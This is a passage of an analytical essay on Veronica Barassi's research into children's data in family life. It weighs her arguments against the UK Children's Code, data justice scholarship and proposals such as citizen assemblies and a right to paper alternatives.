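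Barassi argued that smart speakers, appliances and security cameras collect "home life data", a mixture of family, household and "highly contextual" data. Biometric Update's *Report warns of smart home tech impact on children’s privacy* notes that the term also covers biometric data, such as voices and faces. A kitchen speaker may pick up a father ordering nappies, a daughter singing and a grandmother discussing her hip. Privacy policies divide data into individuals' "personal data", which is a poor fit for data that mixes several family members.

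Her main example was Amazon's Household Profiles, which let a family share services and add up to four children. She could not tell from Amazon's policies how the company used her children's data. RICentral's *Call for smart home devices to bake in privacy safeguards for kids* points out that Amazon had a children's privacy disclosure that did not specifically cover children whom a device recorded in passing. Amazon did not answer the reporter's questions.

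Barassi asked the ICO to review how home life data affects children's privacy, a request that Goldsmiths, University of London also publicised in *Children 'need protection' from AI home tech*. She also asked it to include home automation and home life data in the new code. This second request appears in the report's introduction, which the blogger Dissent (2018) reprinted in *‘Home Life Data’ and Children’s Privacy*.

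The resulting Age Appropriate Design Code, usually called the Children's Code and enforceable since 2021, met much of the second request. The ICO's *Connected toys and devices*, the code's fourteenth standard, mentions smart speakers and recognises that people of different ages share them. The default service must suit all children, including visitors. Providers should tell buyers before setup that a device processes personal data, and a speaker should not collect any while waiting for its wake word. The code also covers services that adults buy but children are likely to use. This was one of Barassi's concerns, although Parliament had decided on that scope before she wrote.

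The standard recommends separate user profiles for members of the household, though it doesn't use the term "home life data". Separate profiles would help a company treat a child as a child, but they don't prevent it from linking the profiles in one home, which was Barassi's worry. They also don't identify who is speaking in a recording of three generations talking at once.

*Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*, official guidance last updated in August 2026, lists the code's 15 standards, including one that services should switch profiling off by default. Since 5 February 2026, data protection law itself has required online services that children are likely to use to take account of children's need for special protection. The ICO revised its guidance in May and now tells organisations to avoid profiling children or making automated decisions about them "wherever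 possible", according to a legal note on Mondaq.

Enforcement has been slower. 5Rights Foundation's *ICO's Children's Code Strategy 2024-25* (2024) complained that the ICO had issued no fines under the code in three years and had refused to name 11 services to which it had sent notices. 5Rights campaigned for the code and wanted tougher action, but its complaint about the ICO's priorities is hard to dismiss. The regulator focused on social media and video-sharing platforms in 2024/5 (ICO, 2025), while 5Rights thought educational technology also posed a very high risk because its data could affect a child's prospects. In February 2026, the ICO fined an online platform £14 million, partly for using the data of under-13s without a lawful basis.

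Two of Barassi's main concerns, baby trackers and schools, remain largely outside the Children's Code. The code applies to services that children are likely to access, so it doesn't cover a baby tracker that only parents use, although general data protection law still covers the baby's data. The ICO is discussing a separate code for educational technology with the government, and has yet to revise the Children's Code itself.

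### The birth certificate

Parents in England must register a birth within 42 days, which creates a lifelong record that the baby can't consent to and the parents can't refuse. This fits Barassi's description of people being datafied by others "without their consent or control". Registration is also a right under Article 7 of the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which says that every child shall be registered immediately after birth. It protects children, since a person without a birth certificate may struggle to enrol in school or prove a nationality. UNICEF estimated in 2024 that about 150 million children under five were unregistered. The problem for these children is too little data, so lack of consent alone cannot be what makes datafying a child wrong.

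Barassi can reply that a birth certificate and a broker's profile do very different things. The certificate records a few facts for a public purpose and gives the child a claim on the state. The family has a copy and can ask the registrar to correct a mistake. A profile contains guesses about what the child is like, and the family usually doesn't know who holds it. The objection doesn't undermine the complaint in Barassi's chapter that companies and governments use children's data in "non-transparent and non-accountable ways". But this reply makes consent less important to her argument. A vaccination record or a school register may be acceptable without consent, until someone uses it to predict which children will cause trouble.

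### Waiting for the children to grow up

There is little evidence that childhood profiles shape adult lives. In her TEDx talk, Barassi lists banks, insurers and employers that use data to judge adults, and warns that data about her daughters "may be used to judge them in the future". Her project was too short to test this, and babies whose mothers used the pregnancy apps in her first study are still only about ten.

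If lawmakers wait for proof from adult lives, a whole generation will have grown up before they act, and some of the data will be impossible to take back. This is the best reply to the objection that the harm is unproven. It justifies precautions against profiling, but it doesn't show that the damage has already happened.

Evidence is better for what institutions do with children's records in the shorter term. Fondazione Bassetti's *Datafied Childhoods* (2024) discusses a book that distinguishes allocative harms, in which people lose a resource or an opportunity, from representational ones, in which a system portrays them unfairly. The book considers England's A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. When the pandemic stopped the exams in 2020, the regulator used a model that combined teachers' rankings with each school's past results. The model lowered about 39% of the grades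 teachers had proposed. A strong pupil at a school with a weak record could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' results, the judgement by group that Barassi fears. After protests, the government dropped the model within days.

The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, went further. Neil Bedi and Kathleen McGrory reported in the *Tampa Bay Times* in 2020 that it had combined pupils' grades and attendance with child-welfare histories to list more than 400 who might become criminals. Their parents didn't know. The office said it used the list to offer mentoring and support. Both cases relied on official records, mostly from schools, so they support Barassi's concern about public institutions much more than her concern about kick counts and nap logs.

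## Barassi's account beside other work on data justice

Reading terms and conditions more carefully would not have protected the pupils whose A-level grades fell in 2020 or the children on Pasco County's list. Research on data justice deals with cases like these, where an institution is accused of using people's data to treat them unfairly. In her 2018 chapter, Barassi called for a discussion of "data justice in family life", by which she mostly meant fair, transparent and accurate profiling. Other scholars use the term more broadly. *Data justice*, an overview in the journal *Internet Policy Review*, notes that they agree on connecting data with social justice but take divergent approaches.

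### Taylor on visibility and refusal

Linnet Taylor's framework is the most useful one to compare with Barassi's. In *What is data justice?* (2017), Taylor defines data justice as fairness in how people become visible, and in how others represent and treat them, as a result of "their production of digital data". She proposes three pillars, each combining a positive right with a negative one:

- **Visibility.** People should be able to appear in data when it benefits them, and to keep their privacy otherwise.
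- **Engagement with technology.** They should have access to technology and be free to decline it.
- **Non-discrimination.** They should have protection from unfair treatment based on data, and the power to challenge it.

The visibility pillar reflects Taylor's background in development studies. Researchers in that field wanted better data on poor people whom governments overlook, while surveillance scholars warned that whoever holds such data usually ends up using it for control, and Taylor takes both concerns seriously. Barassi's families lived in two rich cities and worried about too much visibility, so she had less reason to consider the problem of too little. The birth certificate is easier to account for in Taylor's framework, because a child may have a claim to appear in one record and to stay out of another.

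Taylor's second pillar closely resembles Barassi's complaint about coercion. Taylor told Richterich and Abend in *Global Data Justice* (2019) that public authorities such as schools shouldn't be able to insist that people contact them through WhatsApp or Facebook. Barassi describes how children's schools and health providers force parents to join a Facebook group or download an app. Both think people should be able to deal with a school without becoming a technology company's customer.

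They explain the wrong differently, though. Barassi stresses that the parent couldn't refuse. Taylor asks what a public body may legitimately demand, and suggests that when people have to deal with an institution, the dealings shouldn't involve "the commercial sale of my data". She cites Aadhaar, India's national biometric database, which people use to obtain welfare. Campaigners complained that companies could demand access to the same records. Justice D.Y. Chandrachud, dissenting from the Indian Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on the database, wrote that a "legitimate state aim will not justify the disproportionate means".

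Taylor's version seems stronger because it doesn't depend on a disputed theory of coercion and it allows a school to require some data, as every school must. But it would do less for a parent like Mariana if the school ran its own homework platform and sold nothing. Taylor also says that people shouldn't have to go online for "functions of citizenship". That would help Mariana, but Taylor's reason is that the data ends up with private companies.

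Taylor's definition also leaves out the people Barassi cares about most. It refers to data that people produce themselves, and a newborn produces none. A small change would be enough to cover the data that parents and schools produce about a child.

### Sorted with other people

Refusing an app doesn't solve the problem of discrimination. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data, explains that data is valuable mainly because organisations can combine it to learn about groups. *Group Privacy* (Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot, 2017) collects essays on whether groups as well as individuals need protection.

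Suppose that 900 of a school's 1,000 pupils use a study app, and the company finds that those who have changed schools twice tend to fail maths. The school can then use its own records to find which of the other 100 have changed schools twice and put them in a lower set, although their parents never agreed to the app. Their refusal made no difference because the pattern came from other children's data.

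Better accuracy wouldn't help these pupils either, since the record of their moves may already be correct. This is a difficulty for Barassi, who wants profiles to be accurate. She shares Taylor's worry about sorting by group, but the rights she emphasises, such as self-definition and moral autonomy, belong to individual children. They explain why a girl might resent the label better than they explain why the school's rule could be unfair to every pupil it puts in a lower set, including any who never learned of it.

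### How tidy is the datafied child?

Barassi disagrees most clearly with another account over how much of family life the data captures. In 2017, Deborah Lupton and Ben Williamson surveyed the technologies that monitor children and described the rise of the "datafied child". Barassi credits them with mapping these technologies well but calls the idea "essentialist", because it seems to define children as "data assemblages", as if the apps and platforms together produced one coherent digital copy of each child. Pia's patchy baby log and the false details other parents entered don't fit that description.

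This criticism is only partly fair. A survey of devices describes what they are built to do, which will always look neater than how families use them. Barassi's home visits show that use. But a company can monitor a child without having a coherent picture of her, so the messiness Barassi found doesn't refute Lupton and Williamson's concern about surveillance. Her term "datafied citizen" also differs by only one word from their "datafied child".

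Her language of coercion is open to the same objection. One of her first interviewees, Alicia, was a mother of two in a wealthy part of Los Angeles. She posted her children's photos on Facebook, watched their bedroom through an app, and used other platforms to follow their health and progress at school. Barassi describes parents like Alicia as "co-participant in coercing children's digital participation". This applies the same term to a school platform that may well have been compulsory and a bedroom camera that nobody required. It therefore hides the variety in family life that Barassi accuses Lupton and Williamson of overlooking.

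Barassi could reply that people under pressure still have some agency. A mother forced to fill in a form can still lie on it, as some of the parents Barassi interviewed did. This is a good answer for parents but less convincing for children, because Barassi describes data being collected about them and very little that they do themselves.

Giovanna Mascheroni and Andra Siibak take a child-centred approach instead in their 2021 book *Datafied Childhoods*, which also discusses the A-level grading model. They ask what children do with digital devices at home and at school, and what they and the adults around them think the data is for. A smart speaker, for example, gathers data about a whole household, but its members also use it on one another, sometimes to reinforce a parent's authority and sometimes to get around it. "Coerced" may describe how a child's data was collected, but it doesn't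 describe what she does once she knows that someone is watching, and interviews with parents are a poor way to find that out.

### Persuasive Machines

Barassi's current project, *Persuasive Machines*, might help to fill this gap. The University of St. Gallen's *New SNSF-Project at HSG explores AI persuasion in family life* (2026) gives its start date as 1 September 2026, and the Swiss National Science Foundation is funding it until August 2030. The researchers will do ethnographic work with families who have teenagers in Switzerland, Germany, France and Italy to find out how they experience AI's influence in daily life, adapt to it and negotiate over it.

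The project belongs to a wider research programme described on the Media & Culture Research Unit's *PersuasiveAI Futures* page. The unit thinks the debate on AI influence has concentrated on risks and the technology's design. It sees a need for close study of how people live with that influence, including how they "push back, adapt, and develop their own cultures of AI safety". The unit asks whether people come to trust an AI system as they would a person, what tactics they develop to deal with its errors and bias, and whether they notice manipulative design.

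This picture gives the family a more active role than "coerced participation" suggests, and it is closer to Mascheroni and Siibak's. Today's teenagers were small children when Barassi was interviewing parents in London and Los Angeles. The project's researchers, who have no results yet, can therefore ask people of that generation directly, though not the same families.

Even good results from the project may not settle the question about coercion. A chatbot can persuade a teenager to confide in it, whereas a school can require students to use a platform for homework. The project could show that teenagers are skilled at resisting a persuasive chatbot they are free to close, without showing whether anyone can resist a platform they have to use.

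### What parents need to know

Barassi has sought legal protection for children's data, as in her report to the ICO, and has tried to inform the public through talks and writing. Mariana, who had to learn to use the internet because of her children's homework platform, would gain something from both. A law could limit what the platform collected and where the company sent it. With better information, she would know what she was accepting, though she would still have to accept it.

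Barassi's own interviews contain evidence that knowledge changes less than one might hope. Alicia, who had worked in advertising and marketing, knew how companies profiled people and knew that her choices helped determine how much data existed about her children. She still thought it inevitable that they would grow up with large amounts of exploitable data.

Elinor Carmi, Simeon Yates and colleagues proposed "data citizenship" in 2020 as a framework for data literacy. It has three parts: thinking critically about data, handling it in everyday life, and taking an active part in decisions about it. The term is easily confused with Barassi's "datafied citizenship", which is not a set of skills people learn but a condition that other people create, and which can begin before a child can talk. Data citizenship might partly remedy that condition, since a parent who understands data is better placed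 to challenge a profile.

The Data Justice Lab at Cardiff University has looked at how well such education works. In their 2022 report on civic participation, Hintz and colleagues found that critical awareness doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Many literacy tools mainly serve people who are already engaged, and they have more effect when a particular community makes or uses them for its own purposes. A group of parents learning about an app their children's school plans to buy would fit that description better than a national campaign.

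### Deciding before the contract

The Lab's broader aim is to give citizens a say in decisions about data systems, ideally before an institution adopts one. As part of the research, Hintz and colleagues conducted 64 interviews with developers and people in government, oversight bodies and civil society. One case study examined risk-based verification, which British councils have used to decide how closely to check a benefit claim. Councils rarely consulted the public about the system, and almost all thought they didn't need to.

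The purchase is the decision that matters for a school app. Hintz and colleagues discuss opening public procurement to community involvement, which would bring parents in when Jay, the school trustee, was comparing suppliers. How much this helped would depend on how much power parents had. On a scale that Hintz and colleagues borrow from the political theorist Carole Pateman, inviting parents to a meeting but giving them no power over the choice would be "pseudo participation". Participation would be partial if parents could influence the choice, and full only if they had equal power over the outcome.

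Mariana might then get a less intrusive platform, or a promise of paper copies for families who wanted them. She would have no right to refuse the platform if the vote went against her. She would also need a free evening to attend, and she might not have one.

### Consent by assembly

Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *From Clicks to Consensus*, propose a way to make decisions about data collection without requiring most people to attend meetings. They agree with Barassi that people can't give informed consent to everything they click on. An organiser such as a data protection authority would choose a panel by lottery, balanced to resemble the affected population. Members would hear from companies and independent experts, discuss one purpose for collecting data, and then accept it, reject it or accept it with conditions. Kyi and colleagues suggest passing on only recommendations that at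 least 75% of members support.

An assembly on school platforms might allow pupils' data to be used to set and mark homework, but bar companies from training AI models on it. Mariana could then sign up knowing that people who had studied the terms had ruled out the worst ones. Kyi and colleagues would also allow separate assemblies for groups with different needs, including children. Children would then have a say, which neither parental consent nor Barassi's interviews gave them.

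Kyi and colleagues also want individuals to be able to opt out of the assembly's decision, but for Mariana this would bring back the original problem. Opting out is useful only if the school has another way to give her children their homework. European schools also often process data as a public task, which means they don't ask for consent. Kyi and colleagues suggest that the law might one day treat an assembly's decision as a separate ground for using data. Without some such rule, an assembly couldn't bind schools.

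The proposal is theoretical, and its two worked examples are imaginary. Hintz and colleagues studied real citizen juries and found that ordinary people could understand technical questions about data and make detailed proposals. But the juries had no power to decide, and the institutions that organised them could limit the discussion, often in a way that took the value of data for granted. Kyi and colleagues cite studies in which members of citizens' assemblies saw through attempts to manipulate them. The two findings are compatible, because members who recognise manipulation still can't change the question that the organisers set.

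### The right to paper

Moore, Bloom and Nunes (2026) come closest to Barassi's vocabulary in *Consent, coercion, colonialism*. They argue that coercion is overtaking consent online, and that refusing often means losing a service entirely. They report that some British leisure facilities introduced facial recognition and turned away people who refused to enrol. Most of Barassi's cases don't show someone refusing and facing a consequence, although losing access to a leisure facility is less serious than losing access to schoolwork.

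Moore and colleagues also want a right not to be "misrecognized" by algorithms, which would leave people room to contradict themselves and change. This is very close to what Barassi means by self-definition and moral autonomy. Neither they nor Kyi and colleagues cite her, so the resemblance isn't evidence that her work influenced theirs.

Moore and colleagues disagree with Barassi about the remedy. Barassi took her case to a data regulator and asked for better protection. Moore and colleagues, writing from a Marxist position, think that existing rights frameworks help to legitimise surveillance, because they treat people as free individuals who can manage their own exposure. They would break up the large technology firms and fund public alternatives. They also object to the word "datafication", partly because it leaves out who is accountable. Barassi's term "structures" leaves this out too,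 whereas Moore and colleagues blame big technology companies and complicit states. Their account is clearer, but it doesn't fit Jay's school very well, because the school was neither a big technology company nor a complicit state.

Of all these proposals, only theirs would give Mariana a real way to say no. Under two of their demands, transactions would take place without personal data by default wherever possible, and people could refuse to give data without losing essential services. The school would have to send homework home on paper unless a family chose the platform, and Mariana wouldn't have to ask for it or explain herself.

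The first demand goes too far if taken literally. Moore and colleagues define an analogue method as one that doesn't collect, process or store personal data, but a paper register of pupils' marks does all three. Their demand for an unconditional right to withdraw data before anyone processes it would be hard to reconcile with school registers or birth certificates. A narrower rule would let the school keep the records it needs but require it to offer every family a paper alternative of equal quality. This would cost money because teachers would have to print the homework, collect it and type in the marks. Jay's school had already said that its budget left it little choice of software, so it would probably need extra funding to offer parents a paper alternative.
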